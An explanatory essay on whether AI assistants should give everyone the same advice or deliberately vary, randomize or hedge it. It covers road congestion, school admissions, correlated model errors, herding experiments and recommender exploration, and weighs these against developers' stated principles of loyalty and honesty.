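# Whether AI assistants should vary, randomize or hedge the advice they give to different users

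## When the same good advice to everyone stops being good

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which road to take, where to eat or which jobs to apply for. Uniform advice means giving the same recommendation to everyone who asks the same question in the same circumstances. This is usually desirable, since there seems to be no reason to give anyone less than the best answer. But some options get worse as more people take them. The recommended road fills up, or the recommended job draws four hundred applicants. Crowding is the resulting loss to the people who chose that option. One proposed remedy is spreading, which means deliberately giving different recommendations to users in the same circumstances so that they do not all choose alike. Whether assistants should do this is disputed, partly because some users might get worse advice than others.

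The underlying problem is much older than AI. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described a case of two roads on which drivers, each trying to shorten their own trip, cause more delay than necessary. In 1952 the English mathematician John Wardrop set out principles for describing such situations. AI assistants increase the scale of the problem, because many people who might have asked different neighbors for advice can now ask the same assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that outsiders can often anticipate a widely available assistant's answer, or reproduce it by asking the same question. Different assistants can also converge on the same answer. When Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 language models (the systems underneath such assistants) to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time.

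Answers vary more on practical questions. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) describes six identical runs of six requests for commercial recommendations, in categories such as accounting and project management. The top recommendation changed for four of the six requests. This accidental variation is different from spreading users across options, because nobody has matched the share of users sent to each option to its capacity. An assistant that recommends one road nine times in ten still fills it. Similar choices also don't necessarily cause crowding. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when they use AI agents, but its evidence includes choices of films, books and podcasts, and a podcast doesn't get worse when more people listen to it.

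### Four kinds of question

Shared capacity is the clearest case. Each extra car on a road or diner in a restaurant makes it slightly worse for everyone already there, while another road or restaurant may be half empty. Game theorists' standard example is the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. If they all expect it to be quiet, they all go and it is crowded. The total loss from crowding depends on how people divide between the options, so moving some of them can make the group better off.

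Schools have a limited number of places, so a recommendation that is sound for one student can fail when many students follow it. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied admissions in New York City, where eighth-graders rank high school programs from a list of more than 900 and a central algorithm assigns each student to one. The city tells applicants their estimated chances, and "High" means at least a 99% chance of an offer. The researchers simulated a recommender that points students to every nearby, high-performing program where their chance is High. As more students followed the recommendations, acceptance rates fell steeply, even for students who had started at 99%, and they fell most where students had the fewest good programs within reach. The researchers then capped the number of students the system points to any one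 program. In a randomized trial, 444 students got capped recommendations, and 16.4% of them applied to a recommended program. In a comparison group, 10.5% applied to a program they would have been recommended. No recommended program rejected a student in the first group, but a group that small would probably have put little strain on the city's schools even without the cap.

When the prize is fixed, advice can't increase the number of winners. Suppose a hundred applicants for one job ask an assistant how to make their application stand out. If they all get the same tip, it sets nobody apart. If only ten get it, they improve their chances at the expense of the other ninety. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studies AI agents in the minority game, where players repeatedly choose one of two actions and those on the less popular side win. According to the paper, the advantage of a better model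 may vanish or even reverse once most competitors run the same one.

Giving everyone the same advice can also cause widespread harm if the advice is wrong, even when the people following it don't crowd or compete with each other. *Maternal knowledge and practice of safe infant sleep position in South Ethiopia* recounts that placing babies on their stomachs to sleep was common practice until research pointed the other way. In the studies reviewed in *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, the odds of sudden infant death were 2.3 to 13.1 times higher for babies who slept on their stomachs than for those who slept on their backs. No baby was in more danger because other babies slept the same way, but the total harm grew with the number of families making the mistake. Researchers could measure that harm only because some families put their babies to sleep in other positions.

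A second opinion from another assistant is an imperfect safeguard against wrong advice. On one benchmark, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they picked among the wrong answers at random. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the accuracy of any scheme that selects one answer from several models cannot exceed one minus the rate at which all of them fail on the same question. Giving different users different answers would not raise accuracy either. If an assistant rates one answer 80% likely to be right and the other 20%, giving everyone the likelier answer leaves a 20% chance that every user is wrong. Giving each answer to half the users removes that chance, but lowers the expected share of users with the right answer from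 80% to 50%.

Firms competing for the same candidates can also make the same hiring mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) builds on a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which firms take turns to hire, each relying either on a shared algorithm's ranking of the candidates or on its own human adviser. The algorithm is more accurate than any one human, but its mistakes affect every firm that uses it, while the human advisers err independently.

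Other advice can go to everyone without losing value. Quitting smoking is just as worthwhile when other people quit too, and a vaccinated person tends to protect the neighbors as well. *Vital Signs*, a report on infant sleep in the United States, lists several such recommendations for all parents, including putting babies to sleep on their backs, keeping up routine immunizations and avoiding tobacco smoke. Sleep-related infant deaths fell sharply in the 1990s, and the report links the fall to safer sleep practices, though the effect of each recommendation is unclear. An assistant that varied this advice for the sake of variety would only do harm. The debate is about advice that involves shared capacity, competition for a fixed prize or shared error. A single topic can include both kinds of advice. When vaccine doses are short, appointments at a particular clinic are shared capacity, but the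 advice to get vaccinated can still go to everyone.

### Two identical roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, use a game simple enough to work by hand, which they built to compare AI agents with people. Two identical roads join the same two places. Each takes 20 minutes when empty, plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. If everybody takes one road, the trip lasts 100 minutes. If they divide evenly, it lasts 60. Let p be the share on the first road. Those drivers need 20 + 80p minutes, the others need 20 + 80(1 − p), and the average over all drivers is

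p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Because the imbalance is squared, small imbalances add little to the average time and large ones add a lot. A 60:40 split gives an average of 61.6 minutes, and a 90:10 split gives 85.6.

The harm from uniform advice depends heavily on how many drivers follow it. Suppose a share s of all drivers follow a recommendation to take the first road, and the rest divide evenly between the two roads. Then the share on the first road, p, is ½ + s/2, and the average trip takes 60 + 40s² minutes. If 2% of drivers follow the recommendation, the average trip is about one second longer than with an even split. If 40% follow it, the average trip is 6.4 minutes longer, with the recommended road taking 76 minutes and the other 44.

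If every driver follows the assistant, it can avoid the loss by sending half to each road. Both roads then take 60 minutes, so no driver has reason to prefer the other road. Random assignment works nearly as well. If each of 50 drivers flips a fair coin to choose a road, the expected average trip is 60.8 minutes, because the flips seldom split the drivers exactly 25 and 25. The excess over 60 minutes is 40/N minutes for N drivers, so with a thousand drivers it is 2.4 seconds.

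### One road that fills up and one that does not

In a variant of this example, road A still takes 20 + 80x minutes, where x is its share of drivers, but road B is so wide that it always takes 60. If everyone starts on A, the trip takes 100 minutes, so drivers switch to B until both roads take 60 minutes. This happens when 20 + 80x = 60, which gives x = ½. The result is the user equilibrium, a division of people among options in which nobody would gain by switching alone. In *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) write that, at equilibrium, all the routes drivers use between two places take equal time and no other route is faster.

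A lower average is possible. For any x, the average trip takes

x(20 + 80x) + (1 − x)60 = 60 − 40x + 80x² minutes,

and this is smallest where −40 + 160x = 0, at x = ¼. A quarter of the drivers take A and need 40 minutes, the rest take B and need 60, and the average is 55. This is the system optimum, the division that gives the best total or average result. Boyles and colleagues picture it as the work of a benevolent dictator who can assign every traveler a route.

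Drivers who choose for themselves will not keep to that split. Suppose 250 of a thousand drivers are on A. A driver who switches from B to A will need 40.08 minutes, saving 19.92 minutes. But the switch also adds 0.08 minutes to the trip of each of the 250 drivers already on A, a total of 20 minutes, which is slightly more than the driver saves. Economists call this added delay an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision.

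The possible gain varies. In a similar example from Boyles and colleagues, with 30 vehicles, the optimum cuts the average trip only from 50 minutes to 49.8. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the result of self-interested choice and the best possible result. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) gives an upper limit of 4/3 for this ratio when travel times rise linearly with traffic. For roads A and B it is 60/55, or about 1.09.

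The two examples differ in how the advice affects the person who gets it. Spreading drivers over identical roads leaves no one worse off. The same holds for roads A and B as long as the assistant only moves people off an overfull A until half are on each. Once more than half are on B, the assistant is sending drivers there even though it knows A would be better for each of them, given what everyone else does. At the optimum, three quarters of the drivers are in this position.

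Better-designed recommendations do not solve this problem as long as drivers are well informed and self-interested. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, recommendations that such drivers would all choose to follow can lead only to the user equilibrium. A driver on B who knows the numbers knows that A is 20 minutes faster. The same researchers note that real drivers do not fit this description, since navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze plainly influence them. But unless somebody changes the incentives, with a toll for example, an assistant that tries to improve on the equilibrium relies on users who do not know about the faster road, do not act on what they know, or accept the slower road for other people's sake.

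### Worse off than what?

Each driver on B takes almost 20 minutes longer than if they alone switched to A, but no longer than they would without coordination, since everyone would need 60 minutes at the user equilibrium. The drivers on A save 20 minutes compared with that equilibrium. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares measures of both kinds. "Loaded" unfairness divides the time on the slowest road in use by the time on the fastest, which here gives 60/40, or 1.5. "User equilibrium" unfairness divides that same slowest time by the time drivers would need at equilibrium, which gives 60/60, or 1, meaning no unfairness.

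The second figure is reassuring only because of the travel times chosen. If road B takes 110 minutes instead of 60, then without coordination everybody takes A and needs 100 minutes, because B is slower even when A is full. The system optimum puts about 56% of drivers on A, where they need 65 minutes, and 44% on B. The average drops to about 85 minutes, but the drivers on B are 10 minutes worse off than without coordination. The harm can be greater than this, since Su and colleagues show that the two measures have the same worst case, which is a ratio of two when travel time rises linearly with traffic. The claim that coordination leaves nobody worse off therefore holds only for some roads.

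### Varying, randomizing, hedging, personalizing

Varying, randomizing and hedging are alternatives to giving everyone the same recommendation, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose users ask for a restaurant near the station on a busy evening, when an Italian place and a Thai place are equally good. Spreading means deliberately varying the answer among similar users, for example by strictly alternating between the two restaurants. Randomized advice is spreading in which chance decides, as if the assistant flipped a coin for each user, so one restaurant may end up slightly fuller than the other. A hedged answer states uncertainty or sets out several options instead of recommending one, for example by naming both restaurants and mentioning that either could be full by eight. Every user can get the same hedged answer and then choose for themselves.

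Personalization means fitting a recommendation to a user's own needs, tastes or circumstances. An assistant recommends the Thai restaurant to a user who cannot eat wheat because it suits that user better, and would do the same if nobody else were going out that night. Decorrelation instead means reducing the overlap between different users' recommendations, whatever those users are like. If most people near the station prefer pasta, an assistant that personalizes perfectly will still fill the Italian restaurant.

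## The view that each user should get the best answer for that user

On this view, an assistant should give each user the best answer for that user, even if thousands of other people get the same one. Someone who asks for the quickest way to the airport wants to catch a flight. They haven't asked for help with the city's traffic, so the assistant should not try to manage it.

The main reason for this view is that advisers should be loyal to the people they advise. People can act on advice without checking it only if the adviser is trying to serve their purposes. An adviser who pursues someone else's aim, however good, is no longer really working for them. If a financial adviser put a client's savings into a mediocre fund because too many people were already buying the better one, the client would take little comfort in knowing that investors as a whole did well out of it. Doctors and lawyers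 owe formal duties of loyalty for much the same reason.

Disloyalty on one subject could also damage trust on others. If users learn that an assistant sometimes recommends a road it knows is worse for them than another they could take, given what everyone else does, they may wonder whether it also plays down symptoms such as chest pain to keep emergency rooms from filling up. The assistant might never do this, but users have no easy way to find out.

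### The same condition, the same treatment

People in similar circumstances also have reason to expect similar treatment, which medicine has long tried to provide. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that neighboring communities in Vermont differed widely in how often surgeons removed tonsils. Researchers now call it unwarranted clinical variation when patients with the same condition get different care depending on which clinician they see. According to Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026), researchers have found it in nearly every field of medicine, and decades of standardization have not eliminated it. They write that AI seemed like a solution because an algorithm would give the same answer every time.

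Unwarranted variation in medicine is objectionable because some patients get worse care for reasons that have nothing to do with them. An assistant that chooses randomly between a good option and a worse one does the same to its users. The comparison is weaker for advice about roads and restaurants, where people who choose the same option can make it worse for each other. Each driver on a road slows the others down, but removing one child's tonsils does not make the operation less useful for another child. Doctors also accept randomization in clinical trials, where patients consent to it and researchers record who got which treatment.

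Without such records, advice that differs by chance is hard to check. Suppose an assistant is meant to split similar job seekers evenly between two vacancies, but sends women to the worse-paid one 60% of the time. If everyone were supposed to get the same advice, a man and a woman who got different answers would know something was wrong. But an even split also gives many pairs of people different answers, so the difference between theirs proves nothing. An auditor who posed as 100 different women would expect to be sent to the worse-paid job about 60 times, and an even split would produce 60 or more only about 3% of the time. That would be good evidence of bias, but ordinary users can't run such a test. Errors are also harder to correct, because an engineer who repeats a user's question may get a different answer. A log of every recommendation and the odds used to choose it would remove much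 of this difficulty, but it wouldn't address disloyalty.

### The developers' documents

OpenAI comes close to this view in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company describing that faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them." Honesty, another of the five values, includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

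Sending a driver down a slower road without explanation would be hard to reconcile with these values, whether or not it counts as deception. A supporter of spreading could appeal to a fourth value, harm minimization, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, such as slower trips for other drivers. But reading that value as an instruction to manage traffic seems a stretch, especially given the earlier version.

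The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the document itself. The section dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money is curious about a paid plan, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough, even though OpenAI would earn more from an upgrade. The assistant should also consider OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but should never act directly on that goal unless someone explicitly instructs it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the 2026 revision philosophically and practically similar to the old version.

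OpenAI has a reason for this restraint besides loyalty to users. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral at a very broad level. A similar worry applies to crowding, because making one driver lose 20 minutes so that others can save slightly more in total requires somebody to decide how much each person's time counts.

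Under the 2025 document, the assistant should give some weight to people outside the conversation. When it acts on a user's behalf, it should prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user and non-users. It should also not avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale," may shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI is therefore willing to consider the combined effect of many similar responses, but this rule is about public debate, and none of these provisions deals with crowding.

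Anthropic addresses scale more directly in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to help people on their own terms and from their own perspective, and its honesty standard rules out even white lies. Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which policy for responding would be best overall. The company also notes that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound, and it warns against making people's views more alike.

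Imagining all the people who might send a question is mainly useful when a few of them might misuse the answer. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix want to stay safe, and a few may want to hurt someone. Claude can weigh the benefit to the first group against the risk from the second without considering how the senders affect one another. To account for crowding, Claude would also have to imagine all of them acting on the answer at the same time. The exercise doesn't exclude this step, but Anthropic doesn't spell it out.

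### Do language models follow the crowd?

Crowding would be a smaller problem if assistants paid close attention to what each user knows and ignored what everyone else is doing. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a paper from the US Federal Reserve, offers some support for this. Hansen and Lee reran a well-known experiment on herding. Traders herd when they disregard their own information and copy others. The original participants were 32 finance professionals in London, who traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time, and could see the price and the earlier trades. Hansen and Lee replaced the traders with four language models.

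In one version of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another, the models did so in 97% and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, although in the first they sometimes traded against the crowd regardless of their signal.

In the second version of the experiment, ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake. The price responds only weakly to trades, so after a run of purchases, buying can be profitable even with a bad signal. Herding would have been the more profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they usually estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone. When the researchers told them when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee note that financial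 firms would probably tune their models for profit in a similar way. Giving each client better advice could therefore lead to more herding.

The low rate of herding is mildly reassuring, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make investors' reactions to news more varied. But the variety in their experiment came from the signals. When the asset is worth 100, about seven traders in ten have a good signal and the other three have a bad one, so traders who follow their signals don't all do the same thing. People who ask the same question in the same circumstances in effect have the same signal, so the more closely a model follows it, the more alike its answers will be.

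Hansen and Lee don't address what happens when many investors rely on the same model, but one of their variations suggests that those investors could all make the same mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the switch without trouble. Both models are old now, and their error rates are probably a poor guide to how current models would perform.

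### Best given what everyone else does

When options can fill up, giving each user the best answer often conflicts with giving everyone the same answer. In the earlier example, road A takes 20 + 80x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, and road B always takes 60. Suppose every driver asks the same assistant and follows its recommendation. If it sends everyone to A, the trip takes 100 minutes, and B would have been a better answer for any one of them. If it sends everyone to B, A is empty, and any one of them could have saved almost 40 minutes by taking it.

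Only an even split, the user equilibrium, leaves no driver with a faster route. An assistant that considers only each user's own trip therefore has to spread its users across the routes. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's rule against other objectives, because the assistant is still only helping each user arrive sooner.

An assistant that is loyal to each user should give them all the same advice if it has few users, but should vary its advice if it has many. Suppose 300 of a thousand drivers ask it for a route, while 400 of the others take A and 300 take B regardless of its advice. The assistant should send 100 of its users to A and 200 to B, so that both roads take 60 minutes. If it sent all 300 to A, they would need 76 minutes, 16 more than on B. But if only 80 drivers asked, and 400 of the others still took A, it should send all 80 there, since A would take 58.4 minutes even with them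 on it.

The assistant can do this without randomizing, by recommending A to the first 100 drivers and B to the rest. Drivers who ask later get a different answer because A has less room left, which is arguably a difference in their circumstances. All 300 also end up with the same travel time, so the demand to treat like users alike gives no reason to prefer uniform advice here.

Outcomes are less equal when an option has a fixed number of places. If the better of two restaurants has one table left, the first person to ask gets it and the second has to go to the other restaurant. The second person has a worse evening but still received the best advice available, because the table was already taken.

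All of this assumes that the assistant has rough information about where other people are going. A navigation app with live traffic data often does, but a chatbot normally has no access to what it is telling other users, so its developer would have to supply that information. Without it, the chatbot could easily send people to the road that is already full.

### Beyond the user equilibrium

The loyalty objection applies in full once an assistant tries to improve on the user equilibrium. To reach the system optimum for roads A and B, it has to recommend B to three quarters of the drivers for the sake of the people on A, although it knows that any one driver on B could save almost 20 minutes if only that driver switched to A.

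If the assistant refuses to do so, the average trip takes 60 minutes at the user equilibrium instead of 55, and a thousand drivers lose about 83 hours in total each time they make the trip. A defender of loyalty can accept this figure and still hold that the assistant may not save those hours by misdirecting people who asked for the fastest road. If a user instead asks for the road that is best for traffic as a whole, the assistant can recommend B without being disloyal.

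Loyalty also rules out spreading where the best answer stays best however many people follow it. If 99 applicants for a job already know how to make their applications stand out, the hundredth is still better off knowing it too. A loyal assistant would not keep the tip from any of them. (Lawyers have conflict rules for advisers with rival clients, which raise the separate question of whether one adviser should be helping all of them.)

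The same goes for varying answers to protect against shared error. Society may benefit when some people try an answer the assistant thinks is probably wrong, but a user given that answer for the sake of variety would have good reason to ask a different assistant next time.

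## The view that advice should be spread across users on purpose

On this view, a developer whose assistant advises a large share of a city's drivers is responsible for how those drivers divide between roads. Sending them all down the same road is also a way of dividing them, and usually a bad one. Even an assistant that considers only each user's own trip has to send drivers down different roads until the roads take equal time. Supporters of spreading want the assistant to keep shifting drivers past that point when this helps its users as a group.

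The best argument for spreading advice is that drivers who want the shortest trip on average would choose it if they had to pick a policy before knowing which road they would get. On roads A and B, the system optimum gives a driver a one-in-four chance of a 40-minute trip and otherwise the same 60 minutes as at the user equilibrium. In the variant where road B takes 110 minutes, spreading replaces a certain 100-minute trip with a gamble between 65 and 110 minutes, but the gamble has the lower average. An assistant that follows this policy is arguably serving its users as they would want, although on any given morning it sends some of them, by design, down a road that is slower for them.

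The argument is weaker for people who would face serious consequences from an unlucky assignment. Someone with a flight to catch might well prefer a trip that is certain to take 100 minutes to one that could take 110. A driver could also endorse the policy in advance and still want an exception on the day.

Besides relieving crowding, spreading advice across users could keep one mistake from reaching everybody and could reveal how good an option is when nobody would otherwise try it. These aims need different kinds of variation. To relieve crowding, an assistant only has to send the right number of users to each option, and it doesn't matter which user gets which answer or why.

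### Coins, quotas and rotation

The simplest method is a separate coin flip for each user. Call the two identical roads North and South. If the assistant sends each of N drivers to North with probability q, the expected average trip is

60 + 160(q − ½)² + 160q(1 − q)/N minutes.

With a fair coin, this reduces to the earlier figure of 60 + 40/N, so the effect of chance variation shrinks as the number of users grows. The delay caused by a wrong probability doesn't shrink, because the term 160(q − ½)² doesn't depend on N. If q is 0.6, the average trip takes about 1.6 minutes longer than with a fair coin, whether there are a thousand drivers or a million.

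Assigning drivers by a fair coin can produce a 60:40 split in favor of North if everyone told to take North does so but one in five of those told to take South takes North anyway. The right probability also depends on drivers who never asked the assistant. If 40% of drivers follow the assistant and the others split 70:30 in favor of North, the assistant should send only a fifth of its users there. A fair coin would put 62% of all drivers on North and add 2.3 minutes to the average trip. A developer therefore has to measure how many people end up on each road and adjust the probability, which is much easier for a navigation app than for a chatbot.

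Fixed quotas remove the chance variation. The assistant counts its recommendations and alternates between the roads, or stops recommending an option once it has sent a set number of people there. The cap on school recommendations in the New York trial worked this way. Quotas are most useful when an option has a fixed number of places. Suppose 40 students want places in two equally good programs with 20 places each. If a coin flip decides where each student applies, one program will on average get 2.5 applicants too many and the other will have 2.5 empty places. With 4,000 students and 2,000 places in each program, about 25 students miss out, which is 0.6% of them instead of 6%. This percentage shrinks more slowly with scale than the delay on the roads does.

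The drawback of a strict quota is that every conversation has to update the same count. Random choice needs no communication between conversations, or between competing companies whose users share the roads. The count may also include people who don't act on the recommendation. If an assistant recommends a restaurant's last table to someone who then stays home, a strict quota leaves the table empty.

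Rotation gives the same user different recommendations over time. On roads A and B, the assistant could send each driver to A one day in four and to B on the other three. Each driver's trips would average 55 minutes over the four days, 5 minutes less than at the user equilibrium. Repeated random draws also even out, but less reliably. Over 20 trips with a one-in-four chance of A each time, about 2% of drivers would get A once or never.

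The assistant has to stagger the rotation. If every driver took A on Monday and B on the next three days, Monday's trip would last 100 minutes and the others 60, for an average of 70, which is worse than no coordination. The assistant also has to recognize returning users. Rotation helps little with decisions people make once, such as where to go to college. Those decisions require a quota or a random draw to determine who gets what, and whether either is fair is a separate question.

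### Why copies of one model do not vary by themselves

A language model's answers already vary somewhat, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software running it usually draws one at random. But those probabilities come from training and don't depend on how many tables a restaurant has free, so an assistant can't rely on this randomness alone to match its recommendations to the space available.

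Telling the model to be original doesn't solve this, because every copy gets the same instruction and tends to respond the same way. Cody Collier tested this by asking 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and recording 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 73% of the answers about which book would change the user's life named *Man's Search for Meaning*, and 90% of the answers about what to study named computer science. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer. Giving them a random number to choose with did shift the answers, and so did giving them specific details about the user's situation.

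Collier did the test alone and queried the models directly, without the standing instructions or memory of past chats that a consumer assistant may have. Ordinary users might therefore see more variety. Neely adds that an independent recount of the data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern. Many people can read the same book without crowding each other out, but computer science graduates compete for the same jobs.

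*The Same Dice*, a smaller experiment from November 2026 by Artificial Wasteland, shows the problem more precisely. It tested 320 fresh copies of one Claude model, in eight groups of 40, with no communication between copies. The project, also an individual effort rather than institutional research, recorded its predictions before starting. When asked to name a number from 1 to 100, all 40 copies in one group said 37. People cluster too, but much less. In a YouGov poll of 2,241 British adults, a third chose seven as their random number from 1 to 10, while all 40 copies given that range chose it.

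Another group of copies had to name a number from 1 to 100 that few of the others would give. Most looked for a source of randomness and worked out a number by hand from a session identifier, a string of characters in the text around the question. But all 40 had the same identifier, and 18 arrived at 60. Telling a further group that its copies shared the same surroundings helped only partly, as nine said 58 and another nine said 86.

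The copies spread out when each had a private token, a string of characters that no other copy had. The 40 copies then gave 32 different numbers, and no number came up more than twice. Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give about 33 different numbers on average. Giving each copy a separate name, giving it a list in shuffled order or letting it run a command on a computer worked about as well. The experiment covers one model and a few trivial choices, but the reason for the result applies generally. Identical copies with identical information have no basis for choosing differently, however carefully they reason, so the difference has to come from outside them.

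A developer can easily supply the randomness with ordinary software, so the model doesn't have to produce it. The software draws a number from 1 to 100 for each conversation, and the assistant recommends road A if the number is 25 or lower and road B otherwise. The developer can log both the number and the odds. If the software draws again every time the user asks, a user who wants road A can keep asking until it comes up. Tying the draw to the user's account and the date prevents this.

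### Keeping errors independent

An assistant can randomly divide users between two roads, but randomizing its advice doesn't make its mistakes independent. Giving half the users a less likely answer only lowers the share expected to be right. Independent errors require separate sources of judgment, each reasonably accurate, such as models that learned from different evidence.

If developers had such sources, the benefit could be large. When three independent advisers are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If three people all get their answer from one of those advisers, they will agree, but their shared answer will still be right only 85% of the time.

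In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this problem for news stories that carry an AI label saying whether they are true. Users judge a story one after another. Each has a private impression of it and also sees the label and the judgments of earlier users. Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. The first user does best to trust the label even when it conflicts with their own impression, so their judgment repeats the label and gives the second user no new information. The second user and everyone after them are in the same position. Sixty people may agree, but their agreement is no more evidence than the single label they all saw. Economists call this an information cascade.

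Users have more opportunity to correct a weaker AI. If it is right only 60% of the time, the first users trust their own impressions over its prediction, and their judgments can overturn that prediction, whether it is wrong or right, before a cascade begins.

To see whether variety would help, Lu and colleagues simulated groups of 60 users and replaced the shared prediction with a separate one for each user. The separate predictions were each as accurate as the shared one, and their errors were independent. They ran 30,000 cascades for each setting in their main comparison. In a mixed crowd, 60% of users gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. For these crowds, separate predictions raised the share of groups that settled on the truth from 85% to 99% with the strong AI and from 77% to 88% with the weak AI. When the strong AI's shared prediction was wrong, the mixed crowd recovered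 only 19% of the time.

The researchers based the idea of a mixed crowd on an earlier experiment with human participants, in which the average person gave an AI prediction about half the weight of their own impression. They estimated that about 20% of participants weighed the AI at least as heavily as themselves, which is half the share in the simulation. (Another third did not fit clearly into either type.)

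The simulation is a good reason to use separate predictions if a developer can produce them, but it isn't evidence that anyone can. Asking one model sixty times won't produce separate predictions, because a model that has learned something false will mostly repeat it. Switching between current models won't either, if they share mistakes as often as they did on the benchmark mentioned earlier. The gain also depends on users seeing one another's judgments. People who ask a chatbot in private usually don't, so separate predictions would make their mistakes more varied without doing much to correct them.

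### Learning about untested options

Varying recommendations can also produce information. If an assistant always recommends the restaurant with the best reviews, a better one that opened last week may never get reviewed. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, argue that a site which always gives the most accurate current recommendation will explore too little in the long run. Later users learn from what earlier users tried, but someone who wants one good dinner has no reason to try an unknown restaurant for their benefit.

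Two new restaurants can illustrate their model. Suppose a bistro's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10, and a noodle bar's anywhere from 0 to 10. Diners arrive one at a time, each visit reveals a restaurant's exact quality, and only the assistant sees the results. The first diner picks the bistro, which has the higher average (6 against 5).

If the assistant publishes the bistro's score, the next diner will try the noodle bar only if that score is below 5. Otherwise everyone goes to the bistro from then on. There is about a 16% chance that the noodle bar is the better restaurant and nobody ever finds out.

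The assistant can do better by not revealing the score. It sends the second diner to the noodle bar whenever the bistro scored below 8, and the diner knows this policy but not the score. A diner who is sent to the noodle bar can infer only that the bistro scored between 2 and 8, or 5 on average, which is also the noodle bar's average. The diner therefore has no reason to refuse, and the chance that somebody tests the noodle bar doubles from 37.5% to 75%.

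If the bistro scored 8 or more, the assistant can send the third diner to the noodle bar instead. This diner can't tell whether the noodle bar is still untested or has already turned out to be better, and the second possibility is attractive enough to make the advice worth following. From the fourth diner on, everyone can get the better restaurant. Kremer and colleagues prove that in their model the number of people who take the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are.

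With enough users, the sacrifice is small compared with the gain. If the bistro scored 7, the diner who tests the noodle bar expects to lose 2 points and each later diner gains 0.45 points on average, so five later diners are enough to justify the test. If the bistro scored 9, it takes 80 later diners, which an assistant with a million users would still reach quickly.

Kremer and colleagues report that Waze does something similar. Its president admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about traffic on it. The driver's phone then reports the speed automatically. An ordinary chatbot rarely learns whether a user liked the restaurant it recommended, and without that feedback it would learn nothing by sending people to untested restaurants.

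### How much testing will users accept?

The second diner follows the advice only because the assistant hides the bistro's score. A diner who knew that the bistro had scored 7 would go there. Hiding the score would not work if the bistro could never score below 5. Diners would then know that it was at least as good as the noodle bar's average, and no policy would persuade any of them to be the first to test the noodle bar.

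Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, work out how often a site can recommend untested products before people stop following its recommendations. Suppose 450 of 1,000 films are good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth 0, and the time spent watching either is worth 0.5. Fewer than half the films are good, so nobody would watch one at random. The site's staff identify 100 of the good films in advance. The site recommends those to everyone and each of the other 900 to a randomly chosen half of the viewers.

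Each viewer then gets about 550 recommendations, including the 100 good films the staff identified and about 175 other good ones. Half of the recommended films are therefore good, which is just enough to make following the advice worth the time. In Che and Hörner's model, a good film's chance of discovery equals the share of people who watch it, so the site would discover about 175 more good films for later audiences. If it recommended all 1,000 films to everyone, only 45% would be good and viewers would ignore the recommendations.

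How much testing a site can do therefore depends on how often its recommendations are sound for other reasons. In Che and Hörner's version of the model that runs over time, the site recommends an untested product to very few people at first. It gradually increases the share as a recommendation becomes more likely to reflect a real discovery, and stops if no good news arrives.

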